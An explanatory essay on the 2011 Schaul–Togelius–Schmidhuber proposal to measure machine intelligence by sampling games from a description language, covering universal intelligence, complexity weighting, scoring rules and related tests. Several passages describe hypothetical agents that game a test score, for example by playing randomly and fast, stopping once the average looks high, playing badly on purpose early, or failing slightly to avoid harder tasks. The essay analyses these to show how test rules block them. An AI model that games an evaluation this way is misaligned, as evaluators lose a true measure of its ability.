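# Measuring general intelligence through games: the proposal of Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber

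## What the measure is for and where it comes from

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes a way to measure how generally intelligent a computer program is. A tester draws many games at random from a formal language for describing games, the program plays them without having seen them before, and its average score is the measurement. The proposal adapts an earlier mathematical definition of intelligence, which no computer can evaluate, into a test that a laboratory could run in finite time.

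Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber call their quantity "general game intelligence". They describe the procedure as a sketch and ran no experiment with it. They objected to the narrowness of existing benchmarks. Researchers used to argue that serious progress at chess would yield techniques for real-world problems, to which the three authors respond, "well, no." After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, most commentators concluded that search and a large database are enough for chess, so chess cannot require intelligence. A test of general ability has to cover many tasks, and someone has to decide how much each task counts.

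### Agents, environments and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. An *agent* is a program that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Its *environment* is everything that responds to those actions, including any opponent and the scoring rules. A *reward* is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, and an *episode* is one complete play of a game.

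*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a small example called the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two coins, and before they land the agent guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. The agent then sees how the coins fell. Suppose an episode lasts ten rounds. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, no heads a quarter of the time, and two heads a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 can therefore expect 5 points per episode, while an agent that guesses at random can expect about 3.3.

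If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads show in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%. The agent that always guesses 1 drops to 1.8 points per episode, while an agent that keeps count and switches to guessing 2 approaches 8.1. A tester who used only fair coins would rate these two agents about the same.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it, the *universal intelligence* of an agent π, is

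Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π), summed over all environments μ in the set E.

V_μ(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1 and no single environment can outweigh the others by giving larger rewards. E contains all such environments that are computable, meaning that a program could generate their responses, or the probabilities of those responses when they are random.

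K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. For a typical irregular string of the same length, no program is much shorter than the string itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight that halves with every additional bit of complexity. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The agent's weighted results are then added to give one number.

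Deep Blue would do badly on this scale. It would earn a very high expected reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, attains the maximum of Υ by construction, but no computer can run it. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, treats simpler ones as more probable, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

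The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them. If each had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, and if each had weight zero, every agent would score zero. The weights therefore have to shrink along the list fast enough to have a finite total. Schaul and colleagues note in a footnote that no uniform probability distribution on the integers exists.

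That argument leaves open which environments should count most. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The two positions are consistent because the formula works with any weights that have a finite total.

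Researchers also disagree about how much complex environments matter. Schaul and colleagues argue that complex games so outnumber simple ones that together they carry substantial weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues the opposite about Legg and Hutter's measure, saying that performance on environments with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. How much the complex environments matter depends on how fast the number of environments grows with description length. If the number doubled with each extra bit, every length would carry the same total weight. The slower it grows, the more the short descriptions dominate.

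A deeper difficulty is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) runs the program. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but K is in an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for capable agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showing that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on which machine one picks.

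### The two defects that the 2011 authors set out to repair

Schaul and colleagues make two complaints about the formula, neither of which concerns the choice of machine. The first is that nobody can compute K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for a given environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those keep running without producing a result. No general procedure can tell which of them will eventually stop (the halting problem), so the weights in the formula cannot be computed either.

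Legg and Hutter acknowledged that their measure is uncomputable. They wrote that they were offering a definition, which a practical test would have to approximate. Statisticians similarly use a finite battery of tests to check a sequence for randomness, whose ideal definition is also uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggested a test that would generate environments at random, score the agent in each, and replace Kolmogorov complexity, K, with a complexity measure that also counts running time.

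The other defect is that Υ ignores how much computation an agent uses. Two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one acts at once and the other would need unlimited time and so would never act in practice. A gigantic table of precomputed answers would score as highly as a clever algorithm. Legg and Hutter left out computational resources on purpose. They argued that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them, and that if a new kind of computer removed those limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

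This is a fairly persuasive account of what "intelligence" means, but it is not much help to someone who has to run a test and wait for the agent to move. Schaul and colleagues therefore give each agent a limited time budget and count an environment's running time towards its complexity.

Legg and Veness (2011) also tried to make the definition usable in the same year. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they built a working prototype that samples environments as random programs in a language of eight basic symbols. This prototype stays closer to the original definition, since almost any small computation can serve as an environment. Schaul and colleagues restricted the environments to games, partly because games are quick to compute and partly because many people already care about them.

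### Three authors and an earlier experiment

In 2011 Schaul and Schmidhuber worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. Universal intelligence also had roots there. Legg and Hutter had issued technical reports from IDSIA in 2004, and Legg took a doctorate at the University of Lugano in 2008. Schmidhuber had already worked on making such theory computable. In 2002 he published the Speed Prior, which gives more weight to environments that a computer can generate quickly than to those that merely have short descriptions. In their 2011 paper, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber mention that they could have rewritten Legg and Hutter's definition around the Speed Prior, but they chose games as the more pragmatic route.

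Schaul was finishing a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich, with Schmidhuber as one of the examiners. The dissertation, Schaul (2011), *Studies in Continuous Black-box Optimization*, is mostly about algorithms that improve a solution using only its score. In one chapter, Schaul trains neural networks to play the board game Go and examines how far good play on small boards carries over to larger ones. Schaul and Schmidhuber had also written a 2010 paper together on practical forms of universal search.

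Togelius contributed experience with games. He was then at the IT University of Copenhagen and, according to Clash of Realities' profile *Julian Togelius*, had previously been at IDSIA. He had helped run competitions in which researchers submitted programs to drive simulated racing cars or play Super Mario Bros.

Togelius and Schmidhuber had also tried, in 2008, to make a computer invent games. In *Automatic Game Design* (Togelius, 2008), every game takes place on the same small grid, where the player moves one square at a time among red, green and blue "things". The rules set the number of things of each colour, how they move, what happens when they collide with each other or the player, and the target score and time limit. One setting of these rules gives a rough Pac-Man, with red things as pills and green things as ghosts.

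An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the better ones, then searched for good rule sets. Togelius and Schmidhuber judged the rule sets by learnability. If a player making random moves could win, the game received a negative mark. Otherwise, a second evolutionary algorithm trained a neural network to play, and the network's best score became the game's mark. The search found a couple of playable games, though Togelius admits that none were very interesting. Replying to a reader's comment under the post, he remarked that one could also evolve problems that distinguish between reinforcement learning algorithms, which is close to using generated games as a test.

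### The case for games

In 2011, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber needed a definition of a game that did not already assume intelligence. The usual definitions refer to a player who makes meaningful choices or feels attached to the result. They took the definition of the game scholar Jesper Juul and removed its psychological elements. Under their version, a game is a formal system with rules and a measurable outcome, in which some outcomes are worth more than others and an agent can influence the outcome by acting on full or partial knowledge of the state of play. This definition excludes little (the Two Coins Game qualifies), so the range of games in the test is limited mostly by the language from which the tester draws them.

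Schaul and colleagues give eleven reasons, of unequal value, for preferring games as tests. Several bear directly on measurement. Games come with a score, often fine-grained enough to separate weak agents from slightly less weak ones. Most have a long, smooth learning curve, because they were designed for people to learn by playing. They also run fast. The Mario competition's software could play a couple of hundred games per second, and simple board games allow millions, so a tester can quickly average out luck. Games are diverse, with one for nearly every human mental skill. They can also be deep but short to describe, like Go, which matters when description length sets the weights.

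Other reasons for using games concern convenience or popularity. Games are fun, students like working on them, the public understands a victory, the industry has money, and the software is cheap. These advantages help sustain a research programme, but they don't show that a high score indicates intelligence. Understandability is partly a convenience, but it also gives the measure some support, since a human who knows the game can check what the agent is doing.

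Schaul and colleagues also list ways rival tests fall short of games, but they do not argue for each entry. The table sorts their entries by the same distinction.

| Rival test | Shortfalls that affect measurement | Shortfalls in convenience or popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Physical robotics | simplicity, built-in score, learning curve, track record, speed, diversity | availability and cost |
| Simulated robotics | simplicity, built-in score, learning curve, track record, diversity | public awareness |
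| Theorem proving | learning curve, track record, diversity | understandability, fun, public awareness, industrial use |
| Natural language | simplicity, built-in score, diversity | understandability, fun, public awareness, availability and cost of data |
| Turing test | learning curve, track record, speed, diversity | availability and cost of participants |

Some of these entries are open to question. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, is marked as lacking diversity, but it seems diverse to me because the judge may raise any subject. Its weaknesses as a measure are that it gives only a pass or a fail and that the result depends on the judge. Legg and Hutter describe a human who failed because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. The low marks for theorem proving's track record and for public awareness of language systems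 reflect the situation in 2011 and would be higher today.

A more serious worry is that the two best arguments, the learning curve and the diversity, apply to games that people have made. A smooth learning curve comes from a designer's work, and rules drawn at random have no designer. In the 2008 experiment, for example, Togelius and Schmidhuber had to search for learnable games even within a space they had built around Pac-Man.

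The most visibly dated claim is that programs were "nowhere near competitive" with the best players of Go or StarCraft. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its AlphaStar reached grandmaster rank at StarCraft II in 2019. The two games are no longer examples of unmet challenges, but how programs mastered them supports, if anything, the 2011 complaint about chess. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) observes that researchers had succeeded at games without achieving general intelligence, and NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* notes that most of the headline victories came from systems finely tuned to a single game.

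## How an agent is scored

In Schaul and colleagues' proposal, a tester draws a game, gives the agent a fixed amount of computing time to learn and play it, and records the average result. The tester then repeats this with another game. Most of the detailed rules are meant to stop an agent from raising its score without playing better.

### How much each game counts

The complexity of a game μ is

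K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ),

where l(μ) is the length of the game's description in bits and τ(μ) is the expected computing time of one episode. The formula follows *Levin complexity*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A game's weight is 2^(−K), as in universal intelligence, so with logarithms in base 2 it comes to 2^(−l)/τ. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, just as one more bit of description does. A game that takes about a thousand times as long to run loses only as much weight as one whose description is ten bits longer.

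Levin's original definition takes the smallest such total over all programs that produce the same result. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) also builds on this definition. A computer can find the minimum because it can drop any program once its length and running time exceed the best total so far, but the search may be enormous. Schaul and colleagues skip the search and use the length of the description the tester has drawn. This makes K easy to calculate, but a clumsy description will make a simple game count as complex.

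The running time τ can depend on what the agent does. A physics simulation requires more computation when a character jumps into water than when it stands still, so Schaul and colleagues measure τ with a player that acts at random. They also treat a fixed opponent as part of the game. Chess against Deep Blue therefore has a longer description and running time than chess against a weak program, which gives it a smaller weight.

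### Playing one game

The time budget T covers all the computing an agent does on one game. Schaul and colleagues suggest counting it in processor instructions, so that faster hardware gives no advantage. The agent begins in a learning phase, where it can play as many episodes as it likes and its rewards do not count. It chooses when to switch to an evaluation phase, and it cannot switch back. The tester resets the game when the agent switches. The agent's score is its average reward over the episodes it then completes. If it completes none, its score is the reward it has accumulated, and if it never switches, its score is zero.

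Scoring agents by their average reward per episode guards against agents that play randomly but very fast. Suppose a careful agent finishes 10 episodes at 0.9 points each while a random one rushes through 1,000 episodes at 0.1 points each. The random agent has the higher total reward, 100 points to 9, but the lower average, 0.1 to 0.9. Schaul and colleagues reject the alternative of giving agents unlimited time and penalizing the resources they use, because such "hyperactive" agents could exploit that too.

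Nothing in the learning phase counts toward the score, so an agent gains nothing by hiding its skill there. If the score instead rewarded improvement between early and late episodes, the best strategy would be to play badly on purpose at first. If every episode counted from the start, the risk of losing points could keep an agent from learning much, because exploring leads to mistakes. The reset stops an agent from playing to the brink of a win in the learning phase, switching to the scored phase, collecting the win and then doing nothing more.

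These rules also allow very different programs to be scored on the same scale. A program that reasons from the start can skip the learning phase. An evolutionary program can spend nearly the whole budget breeding players, then have the tester evaluate the best of them.

An agent may still be able to raise its score by acting fast and at random until its average looks good, then stopping, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe. In a game that random play wins half the time, with 1 point for a win, an agent that stops after winning its first episode has an average of 1. If it loses the first, it can keep playing until its wins equal its losses and stop at 0.5. Given enough time, its expected score is close to 0.75, although it has no skill. Schaul and colleagues prefer games that keep running and treat an agent that doesn't act as passing its turn, which would prevent this. But they also allow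 games that wait for the agent, and in those the rules as written let it stop while its average is high. To fix this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count only a fraction of the agent's actions, equal to the fraction of the time that had passed when it last acted. An agent that makes 100 moves in the first tenth of the time and then stops is judged on its first 10.

### Averaging over many games

The tester draws each game with a probability proportional to 2^(−K) and takes the plain average of the agent's scores. A game with four times the weight of another turns up four times as often, so the average needs no further weights. The tester can stop whenever time runs out, though the estimate tends to get more accurate the longer the test runs. The tester can also run different games on separate computers at once.

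A game's description can specify the budget T, in which case a larger budget makes the game more complex and so less likely to be selected. Otherwise, the tester follows a schedule that starts from a small budget T₀ and plays 2^i games in round i, with fewer games at larger budgets. Round 3 has eight games: four with a budget of T₀, two with 2T₀, one with 4T₀ and one with 8T₀. Together they use at most 4 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 20T₀. Round 10 has 1,024 games, including one with a budget of 1,024T₀, but the average budget is only 6T₀ per game. The schedule therefore gives slow learners an occasional long trial without using up all the computing time.

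This procedure gives an *absolute* measure, a single number for an agent that plays alone or against a fixed opponent. For games in which several of the tested agents play each other, Schaul and colleagues propose a *relative* measure, such as a ladder or the Elo ratings used in chess, which rise or fall after each match according to the result and the opponent's rating. They expect this to show more about what agents can do but concede that it is less objective. A rating compares an agent with the others in its pool, so its meaning depends on which agents the tester includes.

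### An example with three games

Suppose the language contains only three games, and two agents have already played them.

| Game | Length l | Running time τ | K | Share of weight | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 12 | 16/21 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 11 | 8 | 14 | 4/21 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 12 | 16 | 16 | 1/21 | 0 | 0.9 |

P plays game A perfectly but fails at the other two games, so its overall score is 16/21, or 0.762. Q's is 0.8 × 16/21 + 0.9 × 4/21 + 0.9 × 1/21, or 0.824. Q, the more general agent, scores only 0.062 higher, even though P fails at two of the three games. If Q scored only 0.7 on game A, its overall score would drop to 0.748, below P's.

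Much of game A's dominance comes from its short running time. If the weights were based on length alone, the shares would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the scores would be 0.571 for P and 0.843 for Q.

### Is a sample good enough?

Schaul and colleagues anticipate the objection that playing so many games would take an enormous amount of computing. They reply that testers can sample as many games as they have time for. This answers the objection well, but a tester may learn very little from a handful of games.

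The three-game example shows why. P scores 1 whenever the tester draws A and 0 otherwise. After ten draws, its average will typically miss the true value of 0.762 by about 0.13, which is twice the gap between P and Q. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so the tester would need around 200 games before the gap was twice the typical error.

When time is very short, Schaul and colleagues want competing agents to play the same games, so that neither gets an easier draw. Legg and Veness use the same technique and note that it works only if the two agents' scores rise and fall together, as one would expect when one agent is an improved version of the other. Suppose an agent R scores 1, 0.4 and 0.4 on the three games. It equals P on A and beats it by 0.4 on the other two. To measure the difference between R and P to a given precision, a tester needs about an eighth as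 many games with shared games as with separate draws. For P and Q, sharing makes the comparison slightly noisier, because P does best on the one game where Q does worst. The advice is still sound, because real programs will usually do badly on many of the same games.

### The weight of simple games

Another objection is that it seems perverse to give the most weight to the games that need the least intelligence. Schaul and colleagues first reply that complex games are so numerous that together they still carry substantial weight. This cannot hold at every length, because the weights have a finite sum, so the combined weight of all games beyond a given length must shrink towards zero as that length grows.

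The decline can be gradual, though. In a language with nine ordinary symbols and an end marker, all equally likely at every step, about 12% of descriptions reach 20 symbols before the marker appears, 0.5% reach 50 and 0.003% reach 100. Fairly complex games can therefore have meaningful weight, although very complex ones have almost none.

Legg and Veness draw their environments from a language much like this. Of the 200,000 acceptable programs they generated, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are more pessimistic about universal intelligence. In their account, the 16 or so simplest environments, with a complexity of at most 4 bits, would have about 95% of the weight. The language that describes the games determines which of these accounts is the better guide to a test made of games.

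The second reply is that general agents ought to be able to do simple things. Schaul and colleagues question the general intelligence of the proverbial mathematical genius who cannot tie his shoes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use nearly the same example to argue the other way. They object that a genius who is poor at simple tasks would get a bad score, when it is not obvious that he should. The two sides disagree about what "general" ought to mean, which no calculation will settle.

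Schaul and colleagues add that if every agent wins the easy games, the ranking will depend on the harder ones. That is correct, but the easy games still take up part of the sample. If two agents do equally well on nineteen games out of twenty, the tester needs roughly twenty times as many draws to tell them apart as if they performed differently on every game. Adjusting the difficulty during the test could avoid much of this waste.

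### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed such a test in 2010. Their *anytime test*, like the 2011 proposal, uses a computable complexity measure, limits the agent's time and becomes more accurate the longer it runs. It differs by adapting to the agent, like a computerised exam that chooses each question based on the previous answer.

The test begins at complexity level 1 with a time limit of one microsecond. Rewards range from −1 to 1. After each environment, the test multiplies the complexity level by one plus half the agent's average reward. At level 10, an average reward of 0.8 moves the agent up to level 14, and an average of −0.4 moves it down to level 8. The time limit grows by half after every environment, whatever the result. No environment appears twice, and the final score is the average of all the rewards.

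Making the step proportional to the reward prevents another way of cheating. If even a slight failure sent an agent down a full level, it could score nearly 1 on easy environments, fail slightly on harder ones to get back to them, and average about 0.5 without facing anything difficult. Under Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's rule, a big drop in difficulty requires a big negative reward, which lowers the agent's score.

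The growing time limit is meant to suit both fast and slow agents. The limit takes about 35 environments to grow from a microsecond to a second. A human will score nothing on these, and although they take only a few seconds in total, the zeros count toward the average. A human who then earned 0.5 on each of the next twelve environments would finish with about 0.13. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed affects short tests, and note that the effect shrinks as the test gets longer. They also let the tester start with a longer time limit when something is known about the agent, and they give a second version that counts actions instead of time.

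They are stricter than Schaul and colleagues about which environments to admit. A random agent must score zero on average, and the agent must always be able to affect its future rewards. Many familiar games fail the second condition. In checkers, for instance, a player can reach a position where every move loses against a competent opponent.

Their paper mentions games as one possible application. They suggest running the anytime test on the 90 games already written in the language of the Stanford General Game Playing Competition, using the number of rules as a rough measure of complexity. Schaul and colleagues thought their idea of sampling a game language by description length was new. The earlier suggestion is close to it, although it involves choosing from existing games rather than generating new ones.

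### Humans against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues ran a simplified version of the test, without the adaptive difficulty or the time pressure. Each environment was a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player could see everything but had to work out which character was which and where each would go next.

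Each test had 350 moves in total, spread over seven environments of three to nine cells. Twenty people from a university department, including doctoral students and teaching staff, each took a test. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation, was run on the same twenty tests. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen the settings for Q-learning by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same general kind.

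Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the humans 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, and the correlation between complexity and score was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for the humans (−0.26). So the complexity measure predicted difficulty to some extent, but the score did not distinguish university researchers from an algorithm that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider very intelligent.

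They concluded that the test was probably not general enough. The sample was small and the tuning had helped Q-learning, but they mainly blamed the distribution from which they had drawn the environments. A distribution that favours short descriptions produces mostly simple patterns and hardly any rich interaction, and gives people little chance to build on what they already know. Legg and Veness similarly attributed the result to the environments' simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

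*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that Sanghi and Dowe had already shown in 2003 that simple programs could get results similar to a human's on ordinary IQ tests. The newer test had a much better mathematical foundation but had the same kind of problem. The same concern applies to Schaul and colleagues' measure, which also favours short descriptions, unless short descriptions in the game language produce interesting games.

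### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness's prototype, *Algorithmic IQ*, omits the adaptive machinery. Its environment is a random program that, in each cycle, reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Programs that need more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle are excluded. An extra bit determines whether the signs of all the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

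Shorter programs automatically come up more often, so nobody has to calculate complexities, which saves a great deal of work. An older test based on letter sequences needed more than two trillion program runs to establish the complexity of one 15-symbol program. The drawback is that the tester learns only the length of one program for an environment, not the environment's true complexity. Schaul and colleagues' use of description length has the same limitation.

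For most agents, Legg and Veness ran 10,000 samples per test. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as they had expected. Random play scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of the ideal agent AIXI, scored highest. In shorter episodes, every agent that learned scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly.

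Schaul and colleagues' rules could have ranked the agents differently. Algorithmic IQ counts rewards from the first cycle onwards, so a slow learner's early mistakes lower its score, whereas mistakes made in a separate learning phase would not count. But Algorithmic IQ does not penalize agents for computing time. MC-AIXI took much more computation to run than the others, and its score rose when Legg and Veness let it search more before each action. Under a time limit, more searching would leave less time for learning and play.

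Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiments with newly generated programs. The simpler agents' best scores were within about 1.4 points of the originals. MC-AIXI's differed by up to 4.3 points, perhaps because Legg and Veness had not reported their exact settings. The agents' order by best score stayed the same. Legg and Veness had found that changing the number of available actions made no qualitative difference, but Vadinský found that it changed the ranking. Most agents got worse as the number of actions grew, especially MC-AIXI, possibly because their settings suited the standard version too closely.

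Scores depended heavily on the agents' settings. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI in the longest episodes and grouped them by similar settings. The worst group averaged about 27 points and the best about 52. A single run of one configuration is therefore weak evidence of what an algorithm can do. A fair comparison requires searching through the settings of every agent, which multiplies the computation that sampling was supposed to limit. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, judged the test reliable on the whole but found only small differences between agents, and suspected that the test's environments were not yet complex enough.

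## Choosing the game language and drawing the games

The description lengths in the three-game example were arbitrary. In a real test they would come from a *game description language*, which is a formal language for specifying games. An interpreter turns each valid string in the language into a playable game. By choosing the language, the tester decides which games can come up and how often.

Schaul and colleagues want a game language that is expressive enough to describe games with chance, hidden information, continuous movement and several players. It should also be compact, so that each game has a short description and many random strings are valid. Finally, most of its games should be meaningful, that is, they should be neither trivial nor impossible, and better players should get clearly better results.

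These demands conflict partly because there are few short descriptions. Only 1,024 strings are ten bits long, so a keyword that shortens one game's description uses up a string that could have described another game. Expressiveness also tends to reduce the share of meaningful games. An ordinary programming language can express any game, but most programs have no designated input, output or score. If a tester arbitrarily picked parts of the computer's memory for these roles, Schaul and colleagues say, "infinitesimally few" programs would be games in any meaningful sense. They still expect clever design to satisfy all three demands reasonably well.

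### The languages available in 2011

The language of the Stanford General Game Playing Competition describes a game in logical statements about which objects exist, which moves are legal and what each move changes. It covers a very large range of games with a finite number of distinct states and no hidden information. But its descriptions are long. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages, or three according to Ebner, Levine and colleagues in *Towards a Video Game Description Language*. They add that almost any change to a game in this language is likely to make it unplayable, which is a serious drawback for a tester who wants to draw games at random.

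Cameron Browne and Frédéric Maire's Ludi can describe tic-tac-toe in only six lines. Its descriptions are trees of *ludemes*, high-level elements such as the shape of the board or the number of pieces. According to Ebner and colleagues, most grammatically correct variations on a Ludi game are playable. But Ludi can describe only a subset of board games.

The encoding that Togelius and Schmidhuber used for their Pac-Man-like games in 2008 is narrower still. Each game is a string of fixed length, and each position in the string sets one feature, such as the number of red things. This is convenient for generating games, but if the 2011 measure used this encoding, all games would have equally long descriptions, whether simple or complex, and only running time would affect their weights.

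### VGDL

None of these languages could represent even simple arcade games faithfully. At a 2012 workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Ebner and colleagues, including Schaul and Togelius, planned one that could. They wanted every component to have sensible defaults so that random combinations would work as often as possible. The result was the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Schaul implemented in 2013 in *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning*.

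One of Schaul's examples is a small game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to find a key and take it to the exit while avoiding or killing monsters. A grid of text characters gives the layout of the level, and the rules come in four blocks:

- `LevelMapping` links characters in the grid to objects. Each `1` becomes a monster.
- `SpriteSet` defines the objects. Monsters move at random, the sword vanishes after a moment, and the player's character has one version without the key and one with it.
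- `InteractionSet` specifies what happens when two objects touch. The line `monster sword > killSprite` removes a monster that touches the sword.
- `TerminationSet` specifies how the game ends. The player wins when no exit remains and loses when no player character remains.

A character wins the game by removing the exit, which it can do only with the key. Without the key, it bounces off the exit. When it touches the key, the key disappears and the character changes to the version that has it. That version removes the exit on contact.

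The description is 26 lines long. Schaul also wrote simplified versions of Space Invaders, Frogger, Pac-Man, Sokoban and Super Mario, among others. None of the listed games needs more than 40 lines. These line counts exclude the level, which a tester would also have to draw.

VGDL descriptions can be this short because the language comes with a library of ready-made behaviour. `killSprite`, for example, is the name of a piece of Python code. The 2011 measure includes the length of the description but not of the interpreter, so the code in the library adds nothing to the measured length. Schaul's Lunar Lander has continuous physics but takes 13 lines, half as many as the Zelda-like game, because gravity is a built-in option. In a language without built-in gravity, Lunar Lander could easily be longer than the Zelda-like game.

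### What universality leaves open

Ludi's successor, Ludii, is far more expressive. *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) proved that Ludii can describe every finite *extensive-form game*, meaning any game that can be written out as a finite tree of positions and moves, including games with chance and hidden information. Michael Thielscher had proved the same in 2011 for an extended version of the Stanford language.

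The proof copies the whole tree into the game description. The board has a point for every node of the tree, and markers move along the branches. Each player has a copy that shows only what that player knows, and another copy, hidden from everyone, tracks the true position. Ludii normally describes tic-tac-toe in 12 short lines, but the method in the proof would need three copies of a tree with about 550,000 nodes.

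A test that favours short descriptions would almost never draw a game written that way. Soemers and colleagues doubt that the method is efficient for implementing real games. Their theorem means that Ludii excludes no finite game, but it does not establish how short the descriptions are or how many random ones produce games worth playing.

### Changing the language changes the ranking

Suppose a new keyword shortens game A's description by two bits and leaves the descriptions of games B and C unchanged. A's complexity drops from 12 to 10, and the three games' shares of the weight become 64/69, 4/69 and 1/69. The overall score of P, the specialist, rises from 0.762 to 0.928, while Q's falls from 0.824 to 0.807. P now ranks above Q, although neither agent plays any differently. A one-bit reduction would also have reversed the ranking, with P scoring 0.865 and Q 0.814.

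The interpreter's speed matters too, because running time counts towards complexity. *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for two-player board games without hidden information that runs on graphics processors. In a comparison set up for machine learning, Ludax was up to about 3 times as fast as Ludii at English draughts and up to about 450 times as fast at Hex. If a tester measured running time by these speeds, moving from Ludii to Ludax would increase Hex's weight relative to draughts about 150-fold, as if Hex's description had become about seven bits shorter, with no change to the rules of either game. Counting processor instructions, as Schaul and colleagues suggest, removes some of the effect of hardware, but the count still depends on how well the interpreter is written.

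Leike and Hutter showed how far such changes can go for universal intelligence. Their example uses AIXI, the agent constructed to score highest. In one environment, an agent that starts with the same action as AIXI never gets any reward, while an agent that starts with any other action always gets the full reward. Leike and Hutter choose a weighting that gives this environment, for example, 99.9% of the total weight and leaves 0.1% for all the others. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. For the other environments, the change is equivalent to adding only about ten bits to each description.

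They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some universal machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The construction gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent acts as the favoured agent would, and gives no reward after the first deviation.

These results prove that any ranking by universal intelligence can be changed by choosing a different machine. The machines in the proofs are contrived, however, so two sensible machines might still produce similar rankings. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a sensible machine. One could require short translations in both directions between programs for the chosen machine and programs for some reference machine, but as Leike and Hutter point out, one then has to choose the reference machine.

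The traps in these proofs would be much less effective under the 2011 rules, because an agent that opens badly loses only one episode and, during the learning phase, can try another opening in the next. But a change of weights could still reverse a ranking, as it did with P and Q. The most practical safeguard is to repeat the test in several languages and see whether the ranking holds. Schaul and colleagues favoured several competitions with different languages over a single definitive one.

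### Do meaningless games matter?

Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that most games drawn at random may be meaningless. They reply, much as they do about easy games, that all agents score alike on trivial games and on impossible ones, so the interesting games determine the ranking. If the scores end up bunched together, the tester can rescale them.

This protects the ranking but requires a longer test, as easy games do. If only a fraction f of the games separates two agents, the tester needs about 1/f times as many games when both agents play the same ones. If each agent gets its own draw, and the games that don't separate them are a mixture of certain wins and certain losses, the number needed grows roughly as 1/f². When f is 1%, the tester needs about 100 times as many games in the first case and about 10,000 times as many in the second.

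The reply also doesn't account for games of luck. Two agents have the same expected score at guessing a coin toss, but in any finite test one of them will probably win more often. Giving both agents the same games doesn't remove this noise unless the coin also falls the same way for both.

### Random games in VGDL

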